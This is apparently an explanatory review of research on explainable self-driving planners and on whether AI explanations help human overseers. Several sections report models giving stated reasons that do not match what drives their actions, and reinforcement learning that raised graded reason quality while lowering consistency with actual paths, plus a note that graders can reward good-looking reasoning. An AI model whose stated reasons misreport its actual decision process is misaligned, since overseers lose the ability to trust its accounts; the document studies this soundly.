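The new planner predicts the concepts poorly yet drives almost like the original, which is suspicious. If its reward layer relied only on whether each named concept was present, errors this common should have led it to make quite different choices. Most of the concepts may hardly affect which path it chooses, or their scores may carry information beyond the named concepts, the same leakage that affects concept models of birds. Low precision doesn't prove leakage, because the reward layer uses the exact scores,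 which may be informative even when a yes-or-no reading of them is poor. The team could check by training the same network with meaningless labels in place of the concepts, much as De Santis and colleagues did with random words. If the car drove just as well, the named concepts would explain little of its driving.

### The traffic cone and the cyclist

The team installed CW-Net in a Motional robotaxi and tested it on a private track, with a safety driver who could take over. Motional chose an experimental planner partly because it was likely to do surprising things that would need explaining.

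In one test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The safety driver assumed the cone was the cause, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. According to the display, the car was approaching a stopped vehicle, but there wasn't one. Tomov attributes the mistake to the planner's training data, and says the explanation helped the researchers understand, predict and fix the behaviour.

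Removing the cone was enough to refute the driver's theory, which anyone could have done without CW-Net. The display provided a better theory to test next. CW-Net also makes that theory easy to test, because an engineer can set the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero and see whether the reward layer then selects driving on.

The concept scores also suggested a broader fault in the 2024 version. On the track and in a large car park with tight lanes, they tended to indicate that the car was close to another vehicle and should be stationary. The team suspected this was why the car generally drove too slowly, but said confirming it would take a long validation process.

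The cyclist test has more serious implications. The car consistently stopped when it approached a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed the planner was responding to the cyclist. But the display showed a low score for "close to cyclist". The driver noticed this and became more cautious around the cyclist before anyone had established the full cause.

The caution was justified. The Rundown explains that the engineers had not set up the experimental planner to receive information about cyclists, although the perception system had detected this one. The paths the planner chose would have led to a collision, and the car stopped only because a separate emergency braking system intervened when the car got too close to the cyclist. Watching the car stop, or counting its collisions, would have suggested that the planner was working.

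This is probably the best example of how an explanation can prevent injuries. A driver who trusts the planner might wait for it to brake, and the emergency system might act too late. Still, the low score was less informative than it sounds, because a planner that never receives information about cyclists would give them a low score in every scene, whether or not one was nearby. An engineer could have found the same fault by reading the list of inputs, and a validation score near zero for cyclists would have revealed a problem before anyone drove the car. The explanation was most useful to the safety driver, who may not have had access to the input list or the validation score.

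### Could other people use the explanations?

Tests with a few safety drivers can't show whether explanations help people generally, so the team also ran online studies. In the 2024 version, 120 people watched videos of three surprising events from the track. Half saw CW-Net's explanation, and the control group read only that the car had learned to drive from human experts. Each person then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the safety driver's mistaken original theory.

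This design made it easy for the explanations to succeed. If people blame a traffic cone, almost any message that names another cause, even a false one, should make them agree less that the cone was to blame. The researchers did not ask whether people agreed with the correct theory, because the explanations more or less stated it.

The *Nature* paper describes stronger studies. According to The Rundown, one involved nine experts from Motional and 30 people without expertise. Another compared CW-Net's concepts with information about the car's speed and steering, and analysed the answers of 99 people who had passed attention checks. This is a better control because speed and steering also help people predict what a car will do. People who saw the concepts predicted the car's behaviour better, including during surprising events.

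The 99-person study used recordings from public roads in Las Vegas, made while a human was driving the car. Participants watched them on a screen and had no responsibility for the vehicle. The results therefore support the claim that the concepts help people anticipate a planner's behaviour, but they don't show that someone behind the wheel would intervene in time. According to The Rundown, no effect on crashes has been established. The team's project page describes CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested in limited scenarios with one type of planner. Drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities on the display, the page acknowledges, and they may not be watching the road while they do so.

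### Training one network to act and give reasons

CW-Net first calculates its concepts, then uses them to choose a path. Other researchers train a network to choose an action and report the reasons for it as a second output. The usual data set is BDD-OIA, which has dashboard-camera images with labels for four actions (move forward, stop, turn left and turn right) and 21 reasons, such as a green light or a pedestrian in the way.

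Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues (2026) describe a model of this kind in *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving*. Its action and reason outputs share a network up to the last stage. The team argues that earlier models had a basic flaw, because the part that produced the reasons had no information about which action the model had chosen. In the new model, the probabilities of the four actions feed into the part that selects the reasons.

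The team also proposes a stricter measure for such models, the Joint F1 score, which gives credit only when the action and the reason are both correct and belong together. Of the 84 possible action-reason pairs, 33 count as valid. Separate scores can be misleading because they don't show how often a model gets both right in the same scene. A model that gets the action right in 80% of scenes and the reason right in 70% could get both right in anywhere from 50% to 70% of scenes.

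Hosseini Azad and colleagues report much higher explanation accuracy than earlier models on BDD-OIA, and they also tested their model on a second data set. Higher explanation accuracy doesn't show whether learning reasons helps or harms the model's choice of actions. A team has to test that by training the same network with and without the reason labels and comparing how often it chooses the right action.

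Training a driving network to report reasons as well as choose actions could improve or worsen its choices. Labels such as "pedestrian in the way" might direct the network to the parts of an image that matter, or it might use some of its limited capacity to learn details that help with the reasons but not with the action. Koh and colleagues' experiments with x-rays and birds suggest that the extra labels can help, because their black-box models made fewer errors when they also learned to predict the concepts. Reporting reasons is a weaker requirement than deciding from them, and it should reduce accuracy less.

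It also provides a weaker guarantee. In Hosseini Azad and colleagues' model, the reasons depend on the action, but not vice versa. The model learns which reasons people would give for an action in a particular scene, and these may differ from what caused its own action. Suppose the network stops because of a shadow while a pedestrian is standing safely on the pavement. Given that the car is stopping, the model may output "pedestrian in the way", an explanation that is consistent with the action but false, because that reason often accompanies stopping in the training data.

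The team reasonably argues that people might prefer a less accurate model with more logical reasons, because it may perform better in the real world. This argument works only if the reported reasons are the ones the model uses. A high Joint F1 score shows that the model's answers agree with people's, which is evidence of good labels and good predictions but not of faithfulness.

### What researchers found inside end-to-end models

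Motzkus and Bernhard's *Driving the Wrong Way* needs neither concept labels nor a redesigned planner. They trained a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network the MIT team used to extract concepts from image models, on each of two finished end-to-end models, GTRS and iPad. They placed each autoencoder just before the part of the model that scores candidate paths, where the activations should summarise everything the model uses to choose.

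The researchers interpreted each feature by looking at the scenes that activated it most strongly and the parts of the camera image that contributed to it. Several features responded to a car ahead, with differences based on its distance, type and colour. Others responded to intersections or straight roads. The researchers caution that some features have no clear meaning, and that highlighted images can mislead, for instance when a feature represents lighting or the car's own speed.

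They also distinguish whether a feature is active from whether it affects the decision. In one scene, a feature for yellow road markings at left turns was highly active but counted against the straight path the model chose. A display that shows only which concepts are active, as CW-Net's does, omits this distinction, so a driver could see a high score for "intersection" and not know whether it made the car slow down.

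The number of features matters too. The table shows how five versions of the autoencoder for GTRS performed when GTRS drove using the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's internal activity. The separation score measures how closely individual features match the car's speed, acceleration and intended direction, with 1 as a perfect match. The driving score is an extended version of NAVSIM's and ranges from 0 to 1.

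| Features | Features active at once | Separation | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16 | 0.71 | 0.485 |
| 128 | 32 | 0.76 | 0.418 |
| 256 | 64 | 0.85 | 0.497 |
| 1,024 | 64 | 0.80 | 0.510 |
| 1,024 | 128 | 0.76 | 0.552 |

The version with 256 features separated these quantities best, but its driving score was 0.055 below that of the best driver in the table. Motzkus and Bernhard favour a middle size because larger sets spread one quantity over many features and make it easier to memorise particular scenes. This looks like a real trade-off between readable features and driving performance, but the version with 128 features did worse than the one with 64, so chance may account for some of the variation.

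The version with 256 features also rebuilt the activity slightly more accurately than the best-driving version, capturing 99.5% of its variation compared with 99.2%. An explanation that accounts for nearly all of a network's activity can evidently still miss something that matters for driving. An engineer can avoid any loss in driving performance by letting the original model drive and using the autoencoder only for analysis, but the explanation will still omit whatever the autoencoder failed to capture.

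Even so, the analysis exposed faults that a driving score would not have identified. When the researchers removed the image from iPad's rear camera, the features didn't change, and they found that the camera had no measurable influence on the model's predictions. They suspect that other models trained on NAVSIM's data may not use the rear camera either, because the recordings don't require it. A car with this fault could score well and still fail to respond to an ambulance approaching from behind.

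In GTRS, features for a car ahead influenced every part of the score, including the estimate of whether a path would comply with traffic lights. Cars often queue at red lights, so the two are correlated in the data, but the car ahead doesn't make it illegal to proceed. Motzkus and Bernhard conclude that the model relies partly on this correlation instead of only on the light. If the car ahead drives through just before the light turns red, the model's estimate of whether it can legally follow may therefore be wrong.

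For paths that would hit the car ahead, they found that the same features had a much stronger influence on the collision scores, as they should.

An engineer can suppress an unwanted feature by setting its activity to zero, without collecting new data or retraining the model. Motzkus and Bernhard report that suppressing features associated with errors measurably improved how well the planner avoided collisions, stayed on the road and obeyed traffic lights. This supports Rudin's argument that understanding a model can make it more accurate, and extends it to black boxes that engineers analyse after training. Suppression is risky because a feature that causes errors in some scenes may prevent them in others. If the car ahead distorts the traffic-light estimate, for example, removing its influence everywhere would also remove it from the collision scores, where it is needed. If the model has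 separate outputs for each part of the score, an engineer may be able to cut only the connection to the traffic-light estimate.

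## Driving models that state their reasons in words

Motzkus and Bernhard had to interpret the features inside finished driving models, but other end-to-end models write their own reasons in ordinary sentences. These vision-language-action models take in camera images, write something like "slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crossing", and output a path. A passenger can read the sentence without training, and it can mention things that a fixed list of concepts would leave out, but the car may not act on it.

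### From camera images to a sentence and a path

NVIDIA, the chip maker, describes one of these models in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). The model works in three steps:

1. An encoder turns images from two front cameras into tokens, the small units that a language model processes. The car's recent motion becomes tokens too.
2. A language model writes the reason one token at a time. Each new token depends on the images, the motion and the words so far.
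3. A smaller network, the path decoder, starts from random numbers and refines them in a few steps into a series of accelerations and curvatures. A simple formula for how cars move converts these into 64 positions, a tenth of a second apart.

Engineers can connect a model's stated reason to its planned path in two ways. In one, the model computes the reason and the path side by side, so changing the reason can't change the path. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) reports that OmniDrive works this way. In the other, the model writes the reason first and computes the path partly from it. Alpamayo-R1's path decoder takes the language model's internal activity for the images, the motion and the reason as input. AutoVLA writes its reason and then continues with tokens that stand for short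 movements. ORION passes its planner a numerical summary instead of the text.

In the second arrangement, the words can influence the path but don't have to. The decoder in Alpamayo-R1 can detect the pedestrian from the images even if the sentence doesn't mention one. The Concept-Wrapper Network is stricter, because its final stage receives only the concept scores.

### Does writing reasons improve driving?

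An important strength of NVIDIA's comparison is that the team took one model already trained to drive and trained copies of it further on the same video clips. One copy learned only the path, another also learned short manoeuvre labels such as "gentle decelerate", and a third learned the path and full written reasons. The driving data totalled 80,000 hours from 25 countries, and 700,000 clips had written reasons.

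Each model proposed six paths per scene, and the team measured the average distance between the human driver's path and the closest of the six. The table gives this error in metres over about six seconds, and model size in billions of parameters. Some versions also received the planned route.

| Test | Path only | Manoeuvre labels and path | Reasons and path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size 0.5, no route | 0.971 | 0.988 | 0.955 |
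| Size 3, no route | 0.976 | 0.927 | 0.908 |
| Size 0.5, with route | 0.834 | 0.821 | 0.794 |
| Size 0.5, with route, difficult scenes | 0.994 | 0.928 | 0.868 |

The version with reasons had the lowest error in every row, 2% to 13% below the path-only version. However, the manoeuvre labels alone achieved about half of the gain on difficult scenes and nearly three-quarters of it for the larger model. Much of the benefit may therefore come from telling the network what the driver did, and the rest from explaining why.

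Scoring the best of six paths is also generous, because a car can follow only one. In a later experiment, the path the smaller model rated most likely was off by 2.12 metres on average.

The team also ran a closed-loop test on 75 difficult simulated scenes of 20 seconds each. The path-only car left the drivable area in 17% of scenes (±3 points), or about 13 scenes, and the car with reasons did so in 11% (±2 points), or about 8. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% of scenes to 3%, or from three scenes to about two, well within the margin of error. The average distance between such events rose from 0.38 to 0.50 kilometres, but when the team excluded close encounters from behind, for which the car was not responsible, the figures were 0.86 and 0.87. This is reasonable evidence that the car with reasons stayed on the road better, but hardly any evidence that it avoided other road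 users better.

Stating reasons may help more at roadworks, where cones and barriers override the lane markings that a model has learned to follow. In *WorkDrive*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 801 video clips of roadworks and tested it on 2,032 moments from another 110. In this open-loop test, they measured error in pixels, because the data set records each path as positions in the image, and counted how many proposed paths ran into an obstacle.

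| Version | Error (pixels) | Paths hitting an obstacle (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 12.10 | 14.66 |
| Reasons added | 11.87 | 12.34 |
| Reasons and a manoeuvre label | 11.01 | 11.49 |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 10.68 | 7.03 |

Jiang and colleagues report that reasoning reduced the error by 9.0%, but that figure includes the effect of the manoeuvre label, one of five choices such as "steer left". The sentences alone reduced the error by 1.9%. The study did not test the label without the sentence, so it doesn't establish that the sentence was needed. The fall in collisions is better evidence for the sentences, which alone prevented about 47 collisions over the 2,032 moments.

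The last row isn't a fair comparison with the first, because its model received extra training through reinforcement learning and the path-only version received nothing comparable. In reinforcement learning, a model generates several outputs, and training shifts it towards those that earn a higher reward. Here the reward depended on whether the manoeuvre label matched the curve of the path.

### Delay, labels and worse driving

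A driving model takes longer to produce a path when it also writes a reason. On an NVIDIA workstation graphics card, the path-only model needed 29 milliseconds to turn images into a path, and Alpamayo-R1 needed 99. The extra 70 milliseconds went to writing a 40-token reason, at 1.75 milliseconds per token. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about a metre in that time. *Alpamayo-R1* gives 100 milliseconds as the typical limit for driving in real time, so one more token would exceed it.

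Open-loop tests don't count this delay, because the recording doesn't advance while the model writes its reasons. They also don't account for other uses of the 70 milliseconds, such as running a larger network in a path-only model. In a separate NVIDIA experiment, increasing the model's size from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters reduced its error by 11%, almost as much as adding reasons did on difficult scenes. A network that large might not fit within the limit, but a smaller increase could provide some of the benefit.

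NVIDIA suggests that future models could write their reasons only in ambiguous or safety-critical scenes. This would save time, but the car would first have to recognise those scenes. If it misclassified a dangerous scene as routine, investigators would have no stated reason for the decision they wanted to understand.

The reasons used in training also take a lot of human work to produce. NVIDIA's annotators first watch two seconds of video and list whatever might affect the driver. They then watch the next six seconds, choose the driver's decision from a fixed list, and write a sentence linking it to the causes they found. A second annotator checks each sentence, and experienced auditors recheck 10% to 20% of them. Because this is slow, the team used GPT-5, a general language model, to label large numbers of clips, and recommends that people check about a tenth of the data.

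Jiang and colleagues automated the whole process. Separate vision programs listed the cones, barriers and signs in each scene, and a language model wrote the reason. GPT-5.2, a newer version of the model NVIDIA used, then graded the reasons, and the team kept only those that scored at least 8 out of 10. For the results in the table above, GPT-5.2 graded reasons it had written itself. A person also graded 100 of the reasons and agreed with GPT-5.2 on whether to keep or reject 92 of them.

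In both projects, the label is an observer's guess about the driver's reason. The driver may have slowed because of a noise or because she knew the junction.

Poor reasons can make driving worse. Jiang and colleagues tried reason labels from a weaker language model that hadn't received the list of objects. The error over the whole path was no better than without reasons (12.11 pixels against 12.10). Over the first five points, which matter most for avoiding an immediate collision, the error rose from 0.74 to 0.83.

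Driving may get worse in some scenes even when it improves on average, and one of NVIDIA's examples shows how this might happen. At a construction site, an early version of Alpamayo-R1 wrote that it was following a red car at a steady speed and not reacting to any obstacle, although barriers were in its way. A path based on this sentence would be worse than one based on the images.

### What happens when researchers change the reason?

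If a model acts on its stated reason, changing the reason should change the path. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CausalDriveBench*, using a scene in which the car was accelerating through a green light. They replaced the model's reason with five others. One described a pedestrian approaching the crossing, and another stated that the light had turned red and the car must brake at once. The other three called for hard acceleration, a left turn and a right turn.

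Alpamayo-1.5, the successor to Alpamayo-R1, produced nearly the same path all five times, even when the researchers hid the camera images, the car's recent motion, or both. OpenREAD, another driving model, also ignored the inserted reasons while it had images, but its paths began to differ once the researchers hid the images. These results come from a single scene, and the researchers judged them by eye from the plotted paths. The results show that a model can ignore its stated reason, but not how often it does.

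Chembu and colleagues also asked 13 models 7,285 questions about causes in driving scenes, for example whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. Models that answered more questions correctly did not drive noticeably better (the correlation with path error was −0.1). Thirteen models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but how well a model answers questions about causes is a poor guide to how well it drives.

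Manalu and colleagues carried out a much larger test, using 799 scenes from one data set (DriveLM) and 349 recorded driving events from another (PhysicalAI-AV). They changed each model's own reason in five ways:

- They deleted it.
- They replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length.
- They swapped in the decision sentence from another scene.
- They had a language model rewrite the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right".
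- They negated the decision using a fixed template.

For each change, they measured the average distance between the new path and the original one. A model might react to any new wording, so they subtracted the distance that a paraphrase produced. They compared the result with how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. Rewriting the decision moved Alpamayo-1.5's path 0.64 metres further than a paraphrase did, and blanking the cameras moved it 3.28 metres, so the effect of the rewritten decision was 19% as large. The table gives this percentage for each model, calculated from their averages.

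| Model and data | Deleted | Filler | Swapped | Rewritten | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19 | 17 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7 | 8 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26 | 17 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 3 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0 | 3 | 14 | 19 | 18 |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. Replacing the recommended manoeuvre with a different one moved ORION's path no more than rewording the original recommendation. Both models seem to need some text in the usual place, but its meaning has little effect on their driving.

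Alpamayo-1.5's path changed with the meaning of its stated reason, which qualifies the result Chembu and colleagues got from a single scene. But deleting the reason had no more effect than rewording it. The most likely explanation is that the images already contain nearly all the information the sentence gives the path decoder, so the sentence affects the path only when it conflicts with the images. If so, Alpamayo-1.5 might drive just as well without generating a reason.

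Even the model's response to changes in meaning was limited. Rewriting the decision moved the end of the path by an average of 2.1 metres more than paraphrasing it did. That could be all the movement needed when the edit changed a small move to the left into one to the right. But a car travelling at 36 kilometres an hour that brakes normally to a stop will, after six seconds, be over 40 metres behind one that kept going. The small average suggests that the path often didn't change to match edits between stopping and continuing.

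A safe driving model should sometimes act against the reason it is given. If a pedestrian is in front of the car, it should brake even when a researcher has inserted "the path ahead is clear". These tests therefore can't distinguish a model that ignores its reasons from one that correctly relies on the images instead of a false reason. In either case, a reader can't assume that the stated reason determined the car's path.

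Without changing the models' stated reasons, Manalu and colleagues also checked whether each path ended on the side the model had named. AutoVLA's did in 187 of 202 cases on DriveLM and 66 of 74 on PhysicalAI-AV. Alpamayo-R1's did in 59 of 121 cases and Alpamayo-1.5's in 71 of 155, about what chance would give. The Alpamayo models may score low because the measure doesn't suit them. They often announce a small move around an obstacle, after which the car may return to its lane. On a road that bends left, the car will also finish on the left whatever it did on the way.

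The high agreement between AutoVLA's sentences and its path isn't evidence of faithfulness either, since the path barely changed when the researchers altered the sentences' meaning. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, such as "turn left", which could determine both the sentence and the path without either influencing the other.

In a final test, the researchers edited the images to remove the object a model had given as its reason. The new reasons never mentioned the missing object, so the sentences depend on what the cameras show. However, the paths did not always match the new sentences. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would move right because of a stopped truck. With the truck removed, it wrote that it would move left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same.

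### Rewarding a model for its reasons

Training a driving model to write better reasons can make those reasons match its driving less well. NVIDIA applied reinforcement learning to a small version of Alpamayo-R1 that already wrote reasons. When the reward depended only on the quality of the reasons, as graded by another AI model, the average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5. But the share of reasons consistent with the model's path fell from 62% to 53%, and the error of its most likely path rose from 2.12 to 2.19 metres.

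The team then added a reward for consistency, using a simple program to check whether the manoeuvre in the sentence matched the one in the path. Consistency rose to 85%, and the path error fell to 1.92 metres. Adding a reward for safe paths reduced close encounters from the original 6.9% to 3.7%, with almost no loss of consistency.

This result is the most encouraging for anyone who wants both explanations and accuracy, since the two improved together. But the program checks only that the words and the path agree, and AutoVLA's results show how models can achieve that agreement without acting on the words. Manalu and colleagues found that Alpamayo-1.5, which had received reinforcement learning, responded to meaning more consistently than Alpamayo-R1, which they say had received only supervised training. This is weak evidence that reinforcement learning strengthens the connection between words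 and path, because NVIDIA's paper describes reinforcement learning for Alpamayo-R1 too, and a comparison of two models can't isolate the cause.

Developers who use automated graders in reinforcement learning for general language models face a similar choice about whether to show the grader the model's written reasoning. A grader that sees the reasoning may reward it for looking good, and the model can learn to write better-looking reasoning without changing how it reaches its answer. Hiding the reasoning from the grader removes this direct pressure and may keep the reasoning more faithful, but it doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because rewards for the final answer still change the network that writes the reasoning. It may also reduce performance, because the grader can no longer give credit for sound steps that end in a wrong answer or withhold credit from a lucky guess.

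### What would a fair test compare?

A model may drive better after training on reasons even if the reasons it states don't affect the path it chooses. In that case, the reasons may have served only as extra training signal, as the concept labels did for Koh and colleagues' black-box models. The improvement then doesn't show that explained decisions are more accurate, because the model's decisions still come from a black box.

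To separate these effects, a team could train four versions of one model on the same clips:

- A path-only version, which uses the time saved by not writing to run a larger network.
- A version that learns from reasons but writes nothing while driving.
- A version that writes a reason and computes the path from the reason and the images together, as Alpamayo-R1 does.
- A version whose path decoder receives the written reason and the car's recent motion, but not the images.

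Comparing the silent version with the one that writes reasons would show whether writing them helps at the moment of decision. The accuracy loss from requiring an explanation would be the gap between the best of the four and the best one whose reasons pass a faithfulness test, such as Manalu and colleagues' edits. The evaluation should use the same closed-loop scenes for all four, include the delay, and score only the path the car would actually follow.

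The test would also need far more than 75 scenes. A team would need around 5,000 separate scenes for each version to detect a fall in close encounters from 4% to 3% by the usual statistical standards. Running every version on the same scenes could reduce that number.

The version without images would probably drive worst, because "move right to pass the cones" doesn't specify whether to move 30 centimetres or a metre. Longer, more exact sentences could specify the distance, but at 1.75 milliseconds per token they would soon exceed the time limit. The model might also learn to encode the distance in its choice of words, writing "due to the cones" for a small move and "because of the cones" for a large one. This is the same leakage that affects concept scores, and it could be detected by paraphrasing the sentence and checking whether the car moves a different distance.

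## Experiments and surveys with people

A written explanation may have little effect on a car's path but still affect the person who reads it. Fazelpour argues that using a less accurate model doesn't necessarily make people's decisions less accurate. Trading some of the model's accuracy for explainability could even improve those decisions if the trade is well chosen, for example if an explanation helps a safety driver notice a mistake.

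A model's test score can't show whether explanations help people make better decisions. Researchers have to measure how well people perform alone, how well the AI performs alone, and how well people perform with the AI's answer, with and without an explanation. Many studies leave out at least one of these measurements, which can make explanations look more useful than they are.

### Can people catch the errors of a model they can read?

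*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear regression model, which adds up weighted facts about each apartment. Some saw the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two facts or eight, but its rounded predictions were the same for all but one apartment. Differences in behaviour therefore came almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model.

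People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were the best at guessing what it would predict, so they understood it better. On ordinary apartments, though, they followed its predictions no more closely than other people followed those of the eight-fact model, which they saw as a black box. Following the model would have helped, because its predictions were more accurate than people's own.

The researchers also included apartments that the model priced badly. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $1.05 million for the bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the model's weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't.

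| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of seeing the weights on correcting the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates first | No significant difference |
| 4, no warning | 397 | People didn't have to guess the model's prediction | Worse |
| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the odd mix of rooms | No significant difference |

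Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights gave people too much information to notice how strange the apartment was. The fourth experiment supports this, because the harm disappeared when a message drew attention to the rooms. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights also did worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating ordinary prices. Bell and colleagues suspected something similar about the people in their surveys who found interpretable models confusing.

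These results may not generalise far, because the participants were not property experts, they received the same payment however well they did, and the finding about errors depends on very few apartments. The readable model also helped the researchers, who saw from its weights that it overvalued bathrooms and chose apartments that would expose the fault. They had time to look for weaknesses in advance, whereas the participants, who were hindered by being able to read the model, were judging one case at a time. An engineer who reviews a planner before release is in the researchers' position, while a driver is closer to the participants'.

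### Accepting good and bad advice alike

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) challenges the common conclusion that explanations work if people do better with an explained AI than alone. In the earlier studies it reviewed, the AI alone would generally have done better than people using it. In one of them, people identified fake reviews correctly 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with help, while the AI scored 87.0%. In a task like that, anything that persuades people to agree with the AI will raise their scores, even if they understand nothing about it.

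Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people, and about 100 completed each version of each task. Participants judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive, or answered 20 logic questions from the American law school entrance test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. For the review tasks, the researchers paid a bonus for scores above 90%, which nobody could earn by copying the AI.

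Some people saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that supported the answer or, for the logic questions, gave a short argument. On beer reviews, people averaged 82% accuracy alone, 89% with the answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. People working with the AI did better than either did alone, but adding the explanation made no significant difference. The same was true of the other two tasks. On the reviews, explanations prepared by a human expert helped no more than those generated by the AI.

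These averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they accepted its advice more often in both cases. Accepting wrong advice is called overreliance.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how overreliance can grow while accuracy stays the same. Suppose an AI is right on 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions. Without explanations, people accept 90% of its right answers and reject 60% of its wrong ones, so they make 720 + 120 = 840 correct decisions. With explanations, they accept 95% of the right answers but reject only 40% of the wrong ones, so they make 760 + 80 = 840 correct decisions. However, they now accept 120 of the AI's errors instead of 80. If those errors are more dangerous than the ones people make by rejecting right answers, such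 as when the AI fails to brake for a pedestrian, the explanations have made the system less safe.

On book reviews, the explanations instead raised people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes there were easy to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing them taught people to rely on the AI less. The evidence on wrong advice is also limited, despite the number of participants, because the AI made only 8 errors in each set of reviews and 7 on the logic questions. A different set of errors might have changed the result.

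The researchers also tried explaining both possible answers whenever the AI had low confidence. This made people less inclined to agree with it in those cases, as intended, but didn't significantly improve their accuracy.

### Do better-written explanations help?

These explanations were mostly highlighted words and lists of weights. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 320 people with the fluent prose that language models now write. Participants judged whether someone's income was above a threshold, or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an older language model that was right about 70% of the time. Three-quarters also saw its written explanation, which was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

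None of the explanations significantly changed people's accuracy, but they increased how often people followed the AI, including when it was wrong. An exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive explanations may have made it harder to tell right predictions from wrong ones. With only 40 people in each of eight groups, the study could easily have missed a small change in accuracy, but its main findings match those of Bansal and colleagues.

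People can also rely on an AI too little. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. The researchers had told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, so most of them would probably have done better by accepting its answers. The explanations didn't fix this, although people's confidence rose during the experiment. The reported statistics suggest a small sample of about 27 people.

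Some studies are more encouraging. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes an experiment in which causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI was wrong. *From Text to Trust* (2025) describes another in which overreliance fell when researchers highlighted only the parts of an explanation that matched the user's own reasoning. A mismatch may be easier to notice when people have already formed a view, which would fit the third apartment experiment. However, *AI Knows Best?* also reports that wrong pictures and wrong text can mislead people more when they agree, and that participants were more likely to question the AI when the two conflicted.

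### What the pooled results show

Individual experiments differ in many ways, so a pooled estimate is useful. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expresses each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how much scores typically vary from person to person. If scores typically varied by 10 points, a g of 0.5 would mean a difference of 5 points.

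People working with an AI did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). The table compares results from experiments with and without explanations, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| AI's output | Results | Compared with people alone | Compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
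| With an explanation | 142 | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) |
| Without an explanation | 228 | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |

The two rows are nearly the same, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers might give explanations less attention. That may be premature, because the rows mostly compare different experiments, with different tasks and people, and average helpful explanations with harmful ones. The results are good evidence that adding a typical explanation doesn't dependably improve decisions, but a particular design could still improve them.

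It mattered far more whether the person or the AI was better alone. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One team found both patterns with the same experimental design. On photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. People who are good at a task are probably also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

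This result is worrying for human supervision of cars that drive better than their supervisors. However, in over 95% of the combinations the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, whereas a safety driver intervenes only occasionally. Vaccaro and colleagues also note that a person who lowers average accuracy may still be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious errors.

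Two years later, the same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI, which includes language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. People with an AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experiments did not test the AI alone.

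This time, explanations were associated with a larger improvement over people working alone (p = 0.002). This is the best evidence so far that explanations from newer systems help, but it has the weakness that Bansal and colleagues identified. If the AI is better than the people, an explanation that makes them agree with it more often will increase their gain over working alone, even if it also makes them accept more of its errors. The analysis doesn't show that people given an explanation did better than they would have with the AI's answer alone. The researchers call such comparisons exploratory and didn't correct for testing many factors at once. They also used AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers, and checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage.

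### What should a car explain to its driver?

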